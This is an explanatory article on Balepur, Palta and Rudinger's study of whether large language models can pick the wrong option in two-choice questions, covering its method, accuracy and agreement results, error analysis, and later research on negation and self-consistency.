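# Rachel Rudinger and colleagues on why large language models struggle with process-of-elimination reasoning

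## How the study asks a model to pick the wrong answer

Process of elimination means answering a question by discarding wrong answers until only one remains. Students use it in multiple-choice exams, and doctors use it to reach a diagnosis by ruling out other conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Researchers usually test a large language model on multiple-choice questions by asking for the right answer and counting how often the model gives it. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2024) asked models for the wrong answer instead. Every model they tried was worse at picking wrong answers than right ones, and its two answers to the same question often contradicted each other.

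Nishant Balepur, Shramay Palta and Rachel Rudinger wrote *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* at the University of Maryland, College Park. Rudinger, an assistant professor of computer science, works on natural language understanding, including commonsense reasoning, and on bias and fairness in language processing, according to her profile at the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies. The preprint went up on arXiv on 13 November 2023, and the final version appeared in August 2024 in the Findings of the ACL, a companion volume to the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

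### One question, two tasks

A multiple-choice question has a set of options, one of which is the official answer. The others are distractors, which Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) describe in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* as plausible-sounding wrong options meant to expose misunderstandings. Testers like the format because it is easy to score. According to the same paper, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4 are multiple choice.

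The 2024 study defines two tasks on such a question. The model has to choose the correct option in the direct-answer task and an incorrect one in the process-of-elimination task, or elimination for short. With five options, the two tasks are hard to compare because a model that guessed at random would score 80% on elimination, where four choices count as a success, and 20% on direct answer, where only one does. With two options, it would score 50% on both.

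Cutting the question to two options also links the tasks logically. If exactly one of A and B is correct, a model that picks A in the direct-answer task must pick B in the elimination task to be consistent. A model can be consistent and still get both tasks wrong, if it picks the distractor as the correct answer and the real answer as the incorrect one. It contradicts itself when it picks the same option in both tasks.

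The model contradicts itself on exactly those questions where it gets one task right and the other wrong, so the share of contradictions is at least the difference between its direct-answer accuracy and its elimination accuracy on the same questions. A model with 90% on direct answer and 80% on elimination must contradict itself on at least 10% of the questions. A model with 90% on both tasks can still contradict itself on up to 20%, if its failures fall on different questions. The two accuracies therefore don't determine agreement, the share of questions on which the model chooses as correct the option it does not eliminate, and the authors measure it separately.

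All of this assumes that exactly one option is correct, which is doubtful for some questions about everyday life. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, had people rate each option separately for plausibility on 250 questions from two of the datasets in the elimination study. In 22.4% of the questions, the option with the highest rating was not the official answer. One question says that Ash retook a test to make up for failing it, and asks how Ash will feel. The official answer, "accomplished", had an average rating of 3.6 out of 5, while "proud" got 4.8. Mismatches were less common when people saw all the options side by side, with the majority choice matching the official answer in over 87% of cases. Such questions also affect agreement less than accuracy, because agreement compares a model's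 two answers with each other and not with the official one. Still, where both options are defensible, a model's choice between them may be close to arbitrary, in which case some disagreement between the tasks is not a serious failure of reasoning.

### Why ask for the wrong option

Balepur and colleagues give three reasons for studying elimination. The first is the consistency check just described. The second is that a model's written reasoning normally explains why its chosen option is right, but users may equally want to know why the alternatives are wrong. The third is that people use elimination in practice, such as when they diagnose an illness by exclusion, trace a fault in a machine by ruling out possible causes, or reject a scientific hypothesis because of new evidence.

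The two-option test bears only indirectly on the practical uses. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion works through a list of possible conditions, shortening it at each step. The authors treat the two-option case as a prerequisite for that. They argue that if a model cannot reliably pick the wrong option from a pair, its errors will carry over when it has to eliminate several times in a row.

### The four prompts

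A prompt is the text that a model receives and continues. The study uses few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the question so that it can infer the task. Each of the two tasks has a prompt with chain-of-thought and a prompt without it, making four in all. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering.

Every prompt opens with a one-sentence instruction to identify either the correct or the incorrect answer. Ten examples follow in shuffled order. The option to choose is A in five and B in the other five, so the examples do not favour either letter. The prompt then gives the new question with its two options and ends with a label, "Correct Answer:" or "Incorrect Answer:", which the model has to continue. In prompts without chain-of-thought, only a letter follows the label in each example. In chain-of-thought prompts, the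 label is followed by a short rationale and then a sentence naming the chosen option.

One of the CommonsenseQA examples asks where excitement would not be allowed and offers (A) a hockey game and (B) a library. In outline, its two forms look like this:

| | Direct answer | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Label after the options | Correct Answer: | Incorrect Answer: |
| Sample rationale | Libraries have rules to keep them quiet, and excitement would bring noise. | Hockey games draw many excited fans, so excitement is fine there. |
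| Option chosen | (B) library | (A) hockey game |

The model performs the two tasks independently. When it is asked for the wrong answer, it does not see its direct answer, so it cannot simply reverse it.

One of the authors wrote the sample rationales and another checked them. They also revised the rationales after trying the prompts on a small validation set and finding problems, but at least one error remains in the appendix. In an elimination example for OpenBookQA, the rationale correctly argues that a horse obeying its rider is not showing instinct, then calls this option "the correct answer" instead of "the incorrect answer". This error could make the task unclear, though it could not explain the results on the other three datasets, which have their own examples. The authors acknowledge that models are sensitive to the wording of prompts, and that a different number of examples or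 different rationales might change the accuracies. They left prompts without examples to future work.

### Questions and models

The questions come from four public datasets:

- CommonsenseQA, on everyday knowledge from ConceptNet, a database of relations between common concepts. Its questions originally have five options.
- Social IQa, which describes a short social situation and asks about a person in it, with three options.
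- ARC, a set of science questions that require factual recall and sometimes several steps of reasoning.
- OpenBookQA, also on science, with some common sense mixed in.

The authors drew 500 test questions at random from each dataset and removed all but one distractor, also at random. The correct option was A in between 48.6% and 51.4% of the questions, depending on the dataset, so a model with a fixed preference for one letter would gain almost nothing. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

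Some questions are very easy because the study chooses at random which distractor to keep. One asks what a kitchen that would hire anybody needed of its workers, and offers "forget" and "wash dishes". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also reduced its questions to two options, but kept the wrong answer that annotators had most often labelled the best distractor. The elimination study has no such filter, so a model that fails there has often failed to reject an option that few people would consider.

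The researchers tested seven models. Three are versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Three are versions of Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. The seventh is the June 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers ran the largest Falcon in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits because, according to the 2023 version of the paper, they did not have enough graphics processors for the full model. They also lacked the resources to test GPT-4.

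The study tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon as base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 has had instruction training as well. It therefore differs from the other six models in both size and training, so comparisons within the LLaMA-2 or Falcon family come closer to isolating the effect of size.

All seven models ran at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. At 0.3 most of the randomness is gone, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. The researchers therefore also had to check how often a model gives the same answer when it repeats a task before they could attribute a difference in answers to the switch between tasks.

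### Keeping the two rationales apart

The sample direct-answer rationales explain why the correct option is right without assessing the distractor. The elimination rationales explain only why the distractor is wrong, so the one in the library example discusses hockey fans and never mentions libraries.

The authors wanted to prevent rationales of the form "The answer is (A). So the incorrect answer is (B)." A model that reasons like this answers the direct question first and then reverses the result. Its explanation gives a user no reason why B is wrong, and the comparison between the tasks becomes much less informative. But the rule covers only the examples. The instruction doesn't forbid a model to reason through the other option, and in the prompts without chain-of-thought, the output doesn't show whether it did.

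The rule is awkward to apply to some questions. One ARC question asks what most often causes sinkholes, and the options are meteor impacts and the removal of groundwater. Meteor impacts can cause sinkholes, so the elimination rationale has to include reasons why they rarely do, such as that an impact needs soluble rock, the right angle and depth, and cavities below that are already unstable. The direct-answer rationale needs only an explanation of how removing groundwater weakens the rock.

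In arithmetic, the rule can fail completely. Balepur and colleagues give the example "What is 2+2*2?" with the options 4 and 6. Solving it directly takes two steps, since 2 times 2 is 4, and 2 plus 4 is 6. But it is very hard to explain why 4 is wrong without first finding that the correct answer is 6. They therefore excluded mathematics datasets. They also excluded yes/no questions, because the reason "yes" is right is also the reason "no" is wrong, so there are not two separate rationales to compare.

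The researchers excluded whole datasets rather than screening individual questions, so some questions involving calculation remained. One gives a runner's time over 3,000 metres as 10 minutes and asks for the average speed, with 5 and 100 metres per second as the options. The researchers later classed it as unsuitable for elimination. That seems a little strict, since anyone can rule out 100 metres per second without calculating, because no human runs that fast.

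### Debate and maieutic prompting

Other methods also give a model or a person a wrong option, but ask them to argue for it. Michael and colleagues staged debates in which two debaters who had read a story defended opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read it. One debater always had to argue persuasively for the wrong answer. The hope is that the opponent will expose the weak points in that argument, so that the judge can find the right answer without knowing the story.

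In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) introduced a method of that name, which has a single model argue both sides of a true/false question. They prompt the model to complete "War cannot have a tie? True, because" and then do the same for "False". They then question the model about its own explanations, and a solver picks the combination of true and false statements that fits together best. One of the two opening explanations has to defend a falsehood, whereas a model that does well on the elimination task never has to write anything untrue. It picks the hockey game and accurately explains why that answer is wrong.

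The two lines of work are more alike in how they check consistency. Jung and colleagues trust a statement only if the model gives opposite verdicts on the statement and its negation. They found a model that accepted both that the number one comes before zero and that it comes after zero. The two-option test applies the same logic to a pair of options.

Earlier work on elimination had mostly used it to reach the right answer. In *POE*, for example, Ma and Du (2023) discard options to which a model gives low probability, without asking it which are wrong. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger present their study as the first to pinpoint whether language models can reason about why an option is incorrect. A similar study, *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023), appeared a month after their first version. It tested models with subquestions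 about the options in reading-comprehension questions and found them particularly weak on those about incorrect options. Those subquestions were written for the models in advance, whereas in the Maryland test the model has to find the wrong option itself and, with chain-of-thought, also produce the reason.

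## How often the models were right, and how often they contradicted themselves

The seven models each answered questions from four datasets, with and without chain-of-thought, which gives 56 comparisons between direct answer and elimination. Direct answer was more accurate in all 56. The table shows the CommonsenseQA results with chain-of-thought. The accuracy gap is direct-answer accuracy minus elimination accuracy, in percentage points.

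| Model | Direct answer | Elimination | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 86.2% | 45.8% | 40.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 86.8% | 42.1% | 44.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 91.6% | 80.8% | 10.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 69.0% | 46.6% | 22.4 |
| Falcon 40B | 87.6% | 53.2% | 34.4 |
| Falcon 180B | 92.6% | 78.6% | 14.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.7% | 85.3% | 8.4 |

Balepur and colleagues found that 50 of the 56 gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level. The six exceptions all came from prompts without chain-of-thought: three from Falcon 7B, two from Falcon 180B and one from GPT-3.5.

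The test is less sensitive than it could be because it treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions. Falcon 180B's gap of 3.6 points on OpenBookQA just missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. The model contradicted itself on about 52 of the 500 questions, so to produce that gap it must have got only the direct answer right on about 35 of them and only the elimination right on about 17. A fair coin would give a split that uneven about 2% of the time, so this gap is probably real too. The other five gaps that missed the threshold would still miss it.

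### Scores below 50%

Elimination accuracy fell below 50% in 18 of the 56 cases, all from Falcon 7B and the two smaller LLaMA-2 models. LLaMA-2 13B scored 26.6% on ARC without chain-of-thought, which is much too low to result from random guessing on 500 questions.

The model scored 26.6% because it chose the correct option 73.4% of the time when prompted for the incorrect one. It could not have done this without some knowledge of which option was correct, and its direct-answer accuracy on the same questions was 81.6%. Most likely, it often tried to pick the correct option regardless of which one it was prompted for. Balepur and colleagues also conclude that the smaller models misunderstood the elimination task, even with ten examples in the prompt.

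Without chain-of-thought, Falcon 7B scored between 51.6% and 54.4% on direct answer and between 47.0% and 50.0% on elimination, so it was close to guessing on both. When the researchers repeated the direct-answer prompt, it gave the same answer only 53% to 59% of the time. Its accuracy gaps were small because it did badly at both tasks.

### Model size and chain-of-thought

Balepur and colleagues write that the gap narrows as models get larger. Averaging each model's gaps over the four datasets gives a more complicated picture:

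| Model | Average gap without chain-of-thought | Average gap with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.5 | 29.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 51.2 | 31.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 14.8 | 8.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 4.4 | 17.4 |
| Falcon 40B | 13.1 | 24.7 |
| Falcon 180B | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

The largest LLaMA-2 model had a smaller gap than the two smaller ones in every condition, and Falcon 180B had a smaller gap than Falcon 40B in every condition. But the gap was larger for LLaMA-2 13B than for LLaMA-2 7B in seven of eight comparisons, partly because the 13B model was better at direct answer and partly because it was worse at elimination in six of the eight. Among the Falcon models, the gap was largest at 40B, partly because the 7B model was so poor at direct answer that its accuracy had little room to fall. With only three sizes in each family, the results support the claim that the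 largest models were much better at elimination, but not the claim that there was a smooth trend with size.

The paper's count of how often chain-of-thought helped the direct-answer strategy is wrong. It reports equal or better accuracy in 19 of 24 cases: 8 of 12 for LLaMA-2, 7 of 12 for Falcon and 4 of 4 for GPT-3.5. Those denominators add up to 28, and the published accuracies show 8 improvements for Falcon, not 7. The correct figure is 20 of 28, or 71% instead of 79%, so chain-of-thought still helped more often than not.

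Chain-of-thought improved elimination accuracy in 12 of 28 cases: 10 of 12 for LLaMA-2, 2 of 4 for GPT-3.5 and none of 12 for Falcon. Falcon 40B lost the most, falling from 74.0% to 53.2% on CommonsenseQA. The biggest improvement was on ARC, where LLaMA-2 13B rose from 26.6% to 57.9%, still not far above guessing. Despite their gains, the two smaller LLaMA-2 models scored only between 42.1% and 59.4% on elimination with chain-of-thought across the four datasets. Writing out a rationale seems to have made them less likely to answer as if asked for the correct option, but it didn't make them good at elimination. LLaMA-2 70B made useful gains on the two science datasets, from 74.4% to 87.8% on ARC and from 67.7% to 82.4% on OpenBookQA, but lost a few points on the other two.

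### How often the two answers agreed

The researchers ran each prompt twice to see how much the answers varied by chance. They measured self-consistency, the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer both times. The next table compares self-consistency with agreement between the two tasks, again on CommonsenseQA with chain-of-thought.

| Model | Direct-answer self-consistency | Elimination self-consistency | Agreement |
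|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 88.2% | 68.1% | 47.9% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 91.2% | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 94.4% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 81.8% | 85.0% | 25.6% |
| Falcon 40B | 91.4% | 67.6% | 54.8% |
| Falcon 180B | 92.9% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.6% | 93.3% | 86.0% |

In all 56 cases, a model's direct answer matched its own repeat more often than it matched the elimination result.

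The two accuracies limit how often a model's direct and elimination answers can agree. Let a be direct-answer accuracy and b be elimination accuracy, both as fractions. The answers contradict each other on at least |a − b| of the questions, so agreement can be at most 1 − |a − b|. Agreement is lowest when the model gets both tasks right on as few questions as possible. If a + b is more than 1, it must still get both right on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, and if a + b is less than 1, it must get both wrong on at least 1 − a − b. The answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the lower limit is |a + b − 1|.

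For LLaMA-2 13B on ARC without chain-of-thought, a is 0.816 and b is 0.266, so agreement had to lie between 8% and 45%. If success on the two tasks had been independent, agreement would have been ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), or about 35%. Observed agreement was 21.7%, so in about 78% of cases the model called the same option both correct and incorrect.

The three figures also imply that the model got both tasks right on about 15% of the questions, both wrong on about 7%, only the direct answer right on 67%, and only the elimination right on 12%. It therefore succeeded at elimination on just 18% of the questions it answered correctly in the direct task, but on 63% of those it answered wrongly. One would expect this pattern from a model that gives its preferred answer whether it is asked for the right option or the wrong one. If missing knowledge had caused the failures, the model should have been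 better at elimination where it knew the answer.

### From disagreement to weak reasoning

Balepur and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence of an innate logical inconsistency in the models. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If exactly one of two options is correct, choosing A as correct and choosing B as incorrect express the same judgement.
2. A model that reasons robustly reaches the same judgement whichever way the prompt asks for it.
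3. The models reached different judgements more often than random variation between runs can explain.
4. Therefore they did not reason robustly about these questions.

Choosing the right option and choosing the wrong one are not equivalent when both options are defensible, but such questions are too few to explain the smaller models' low agreement. A bigger problem is that the claim about robust reasoning assumes the model understood the prompt, which LLaMA-2 13B apparently did not. Its contradictions show that it failed to follow the instruction, but they show little about whether it could explain why an option is wrong. The argument is stronger for GPT-3.5, Falcon 180B and LLaMA-2 70B, which scored well above 50% on both tasks.

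Instability in either task lowers the agreement between direct answer and elimination, so direct answer's self-consistency alone is not a fair baseline for random variation. For GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA with chain-of-thought, the main comparison is between 86.0% agreement and direct answer's 97.6% self-consistency, but elimination was only 93.3% self-consistent. Elimination was the less stable task in 52 of the 56 cases, and all four exceptions came from Falcon 7B. On CommonsenseQA without chain-of-thought, LLaMA-2 70B's elimination results agreed with its direct answers more often (86.0%) than with its own repeated elimination results (83.3%).

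Suppose a model favoured the same answer to each question in both tasks and departed from it only at random, with probability p in one task and q in the other. The two tasks would then disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and repeated runs of the same task would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first and 2q(1 − q) for the second. If p and q are at most one half, the disagreement between tasks cannot exceed the sum of the two repeated-run rates. For GPT-3.5 in this example, those rates were 2.4% and 6.7%, so random variation could explain disagreement between the tasks on at most 9.1% of the questions. The observed figure was 14.0%.

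GPT-3.5 exceeded this limit in all eight of its conditions, so its contradictions were not just noise. Random variation could in principle explain most of the contradictions in the other two large models. Falcon 180B stayed within about three points of the limit, above or below, and LLaMA-2 70B was under it in six of eight conditions. Even if the cause is random variation, a model that eliminates a different option on each run is of little use for ruling out answers.

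Agreement also partly depends on accuracy. Because GPT-3.5's two accuracies differ by 8.4 points, it must contradict itself on at least 8.4% of the questions, so only 5.6 of the 14.0 points can add anything new. Contradictions are more informative when the two accuracies are nearly equal, as they were in *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *StateSwap* asked two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, to pick out either the correct or the incorrect options of four-option questions, with random sampling turned off. Qwen scored 65.5% and 65.4% on 4,607 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. But of the questions it got right with at least one type of prompt, it got only 75% right with both.

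By these figures, Qwen succeeded with one type of prompt and failed with the other on about 18% of the questions, even though its accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. Across both models and a second dataset of Chinese medical questions, the share was between 18% and 21%. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Some of the inconsistency is probably ordinary sensitivity to wording, since almost any change to a prompt changes some answers.

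High agreement would not prove good reasoning either, because a model can be wrong in both tasks. On two-option questions, score-based elimination, the method that Ma and Du use, always agrees with the direct answer, right or wrong, because both keep the more probable option. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions and varied the questions in ten ways, such as by paraphrasing them or reordering the options. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% came from cases in which the model's answers were highly consistent across the variations. Consistency was still a useful signal, since the error rate was about 6% in the highly consistent cases and 34% in the rest.

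In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce an output with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often were also more likely to reproduce clinical mistakes that physicians had identified. Low agreement between direct answers and elimination is therefore better evidence that a model has a problem than high agreement is that it has none.

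### Self-contradiction in newer models

*Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper co-written by Rudinger, asked models to write a question with a given answer and then to answer their own question. Given the answer 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, then correctly answered 77. Such contradictions were common with numerical answers. Missing knowledge cannot fully explain them, because the model could solve the question it had wrongly written.

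Models that reason at length before answering contradict themselves less on some tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models pairs of opposite yes/no questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the same question with the places swapped. The models wrote out their reasoning and answered each question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as a contradiction only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model's errors followed a general bias towards yes or no. These conditions exclude most random variation. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.5% of 4,834 pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did so on two pairs, or 0.04%.

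In one contradiction, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied both that a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and that the salt flat is south of the river. Its first explanation was, correctly, that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. For the reversed question, its explanation was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

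Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, also found that larger reasoning models contradicted themselves less often, but still did so. When DeepSeek-R1 compared dates in sets of 20 items, its inconsistency scores were 1% to 10%. A score of zero means that all of a model's comparisons fit a single order. Open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters scored between 23% and 84%.

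Models contradict themselves much more often when a question is negated, and this is true even of models from 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid would be an acceptable answer. When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. These are strange questions, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error. The researchers screened them for grammar and ambiguity, but not for whether anyone would ask them. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the repeated answers, because in the six open models they tested, repetition became more common as the model's confidence in its original answer rose.

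## Why picking the wrong option was harder

Balepur and colleagues looked for causes by reading 50 rationales in which elimination with chain-of-thought had failed. The rationales came from CommonsenseQA and ARC and from the three largest models, which were the best at the task. The authors sorted the failures into six types:

| Error type | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned rationale | The model justifies its option as correct, or gives no reason against it | Carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, so "carbohydrate" is the incorrect answer to which biomolecule lacks a carbon-nitrogen bond |
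| Reasoning error | A premise or conclusion is wrong | Sand conducts heat poorly, so it will not retain much of the Sun's energy |
| No breakdown | The model restates its choice without any steps | The Sun is not orbited by a belt of asteroids |
| Hallucination | The model refers to something that is not in the question | It rejects the charge "neutral" when the options are +1 and +2 |
| Unsuitable question | Elimination does not suit the question | The runner's average speed |
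| Dataset issue | The question itself is faulty | "Releases heat" and "sweat" are rival answers to what a body does in physical competition |

Most of the failures were reasoning errors or misaligned rationales. The sand example is a reasoning error, but the model at least attempts the right task by giving reasons against the option it rejects. In the carbohydrate example, the rationale is misaligned because it supports the option the model then rejects. The types overlap somewhat. The claim about the asteroid belt is false as well as unexplained, so another reader might have called it a reasoning error.

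The authors also read 20 failed direct-answer rationales. Most contained reasoning errors, and the authors take the difference from elimination as a sign that the models understood the direct task better. The comparison is rough because, with only 20 rationales, any percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points. Elimination also produced about two to three times as many failures as direct answer on these two datasets, so reasoning errors may have been more frequent under elimination even if they made up a smaller share of the failures.

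### Negation

The full carbohydrate question is "Which biomolecule does not have a carbon-nitrogen bond?", and the options are nucleic acid and carbohydrate. To eliminate an option, the model has to find the one for which "does not have a carbon-nitrogen bond" is false. The two negations cancel out, so the model should pick nucleic acid, which does have such a bond. Instead, the model wrote that carbohydrates consist of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, with no nitrogen. That correctly explains why carbohydrate is the right answer, but the model then labeled it the incorrect option.

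Two different slips could produce this output. If the model overlooked the "not" in the question, its rationale correctly eliminates carbohydrate, which is the wrong answer to which biomolecule has a carbon-nitrogen bond. If it overlooked the word "incorrect" in the instruction, it chose the right answer, as in the direct task, and labeled it incorrect. Another misaligned rationale is easier to diagnose. The question was what to call someone who isn't clever, bright or competent, and the options were "ineffectual" and "stupid". The model wrote that "stupid" describes someone who is not clever, bright or competent, and then called it the incorrect answer. It had copied the "not" from the question, so it had lost track of the instruction.

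Balepur and colleagues report that many misaligned rationales came from negated questions, both in direct answer and in elimination. They suggest that elimination already involves negation, so a question containing "not" requires a double negation. But they did not report accuracy separately for negated questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap those questions explain. For questions without negation, the explanation has to be that the single negation in the task is already difficult.

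Even models from 2026 have trouble with negated questions. Yoon and colleagues tested them with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They built 105,048 examples from six benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images, negating each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Models that had answered the original question correctly often gave the same answer to the negated one, at average rates of 37% to 71% across eight models. In Gemma 3, the only family they tested at several sizes, the rate fell from 61% with 4 billion parameters to 37% with 27 billion. When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

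To find out why the models repeat themselves, the researchers copied internal values from a model's run on one version of a question into its run on the other, and observed how its preferences changed. They found that "not" shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Removing this shift from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift has three effects:

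- Some attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, draw less on the word that leads to the original answer ("Spain").
- Others draw more on the words that specify the type of answer ("the capital of").
- Certain neurons promote a favourite alternative, such as Paris.

The model therefore weakens "Madrid" without using it to work out what to exclude. This may not be enough if the model is very confident about Madrid. It is also likely to fail when its top alternative is the original answer, as Paris would be for a question about France.

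In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each sentence, they compared the probabilities of two words, one that fits the negated sentence and one that fits the version without "not". Six open models gave the right word the higher probability in 92% to 97% of the sentences without "not", but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding "not" shifted the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often not far enough to make the right word the more likely one.

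The researchers blame attention heads in the later layers that promote words associated with the negated concept, so "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely even after "not". Switching off attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated sentences from 45% to 66% in Mistral 7B and from 51% to 68% in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tried starting the switch-off at different layers, and these are the best results, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

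The two studies give different accounts of how models handle "not" correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly build a representation of the negated concept, such as solids and liquids for "not gas", and rely less on suppressing the original concept. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and favour a particular alternative. The difference may come from the questions, since "not gas" has natural counterparts, unlike "not Madrid". In both accounts, the model fails when the original answer has too much support for the negation to overcome.

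If elimination failed for the same reason, models should contradict themselves most often where they are surest of the right answer. LLaMA-2 13B, which scored below chance, fits this prediction, but the three largest models do not. On CommonsenseQA with chain-of-thought, their accuracies and agreement imply that they contradicted themselves on 12% to 19% of the questions they had answered correctly in the direct task and on 44% to 53% of those they got wrong. A model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, so uncertainty about the question seems to have mattered more in these models than a failure to reverse a confident answer. The 44% to 53% range is based on only about 30 to 40 questions per model, but the difference is large.

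Some 2026 models made no errors with negation in one test where the prompt specified how to interpret it. For *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated 120 sets of rules, three quarters of which contained loops. In one example, b is true if c is not, c is true if d is not, and d is true if b is not. A further statement that depends on b is undefined on one standard reading of "not", false on another and true on a third. Each prompt named one of four readings, and the model had to give the answer that follows from it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 prompts correctly. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

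Yet in the test by Yoon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated its original answer. It can evidently reason with "not" in a formal puzzle but still overlook it in a short factual question. An elimination prompt falls between these cases, because it uses everyday questions but states the task explicitly and gives ten examples.

### Training data

Balepur and colleagues also suggest that models may have a training bias towards identifying correct answers. This bias could plausibly come from the text they learn from. Textbooks usually explain why the right answer is right and seldom discuss the wrong ones, so a model would see many explanations of right answers and few of wrong ones. This account is speculative, and the researchers did not test it. A direct test would be to add explanations of wrong answers to a model's training text and see whether the accuracy gap shrinks. The researchers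 propose fine-tuning models on elimination rationales, which means training them further on explanations of why options are wrong. But an improvement would not prove that a shortage of such text caused the problem, since practice helps with most tasks.

Models also have difficulty identifying incorrect options directly with prompts other than those Rudinger and colleagues used. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine why in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*.

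LLaMA-2 and Falcon were tested as base models, so instruction training cannot explain their accuracy gaps. If training is to blame, the bias must come from pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Zhou and colleagues also trace the attention heads that interfere with negation to pre-training, which supports the general idea that ordinary text teaches models to favour the un-negated answer. But those heads respond to associations between words, which exist no matter how often the training text explains why an answer is wrong.

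Instruction training may also add a bias. In *Wait, that’s not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with no valid answer. Models trained to be helpful often picked an invalid option anyway, while base models became better at refusing as they got larger. The elimination study tests a different failure, since its questions always have an acceptable option to pick, but the same bias could make a model less likely to treat an option as wrong.

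Further training can also reduce problems with negation. Yoon and colleagues trained models to shift their preferences more when the models were more confident in the original answer. These models repeated themselves less often and lost less of their general ability than models given standard fine-tuning.

### Distractors that are only less good

Some of the difficulty may lie in the task rather than the models. Many distractors are plausible but worse than the official answer. One CommonsenseQA example in the prompts states that people stereotypically read the newspaper with their family early in the morning, and asks whether the other thing they do together when they first wake up is "go for a walk" or "eat breakfast". The direct-answer rationale is that the family is hungry. In the elimination rationale, the author wrote that the family is tired and indoors, and thus "could not go for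 a walk", but a tired family can still go out for one. The real reason to reject the walk is that breakfast is more common, but the rule on separate rationales forbids that comparison.

An example for Social IQa treats the same problem more carefully. The question is what will happen to someone who takes hostages for money, and the distractor is "serve a 10 year sentence". The rationale is that nobody knows how long the sentence will be, which is accurate but only shows that the option is uncertain. A model that learns from both examples gets no clear standard for what counts as incorrect.

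To follow the rule and discuss only hockey games, a model also has to settle on "hockey game" more or less before it starts writing its rationale. Its reasoning can then justify the choice but has little chance to improve it. Direct-answer rationales have the same structure, but there the model only has to start with the option it already prefers. This may be one reason chain-of-thought helped elimination less reliably than direct answer. The rule also discourages the easiest method, which is to reverse the direct answer.

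However, the gap also appears without rationales, so the rule cannot fully explain it. Of the three largest models, only Falcon 180B had a much larger average gap with rationales than without, so the rationales could account for most of the gap only in that model.

If vague distractors were the main cause, the gap should also be larger on commonsense questions than on science questions, where wrong options are more often plainly false. For the three largest models with chain-of-thought, the gap was slightly larger on the two commonsense datasets, averaging 10.5 points compared with 8.7 on the two science datasets. Without chain-of-thought, it was much smaller on the commonsense datasets (5.7 points) than on the science ones (12.5). Vague distractors may therefore make it harder to write a good rationale, but they do not explain why models also pick the wrong letter without one.

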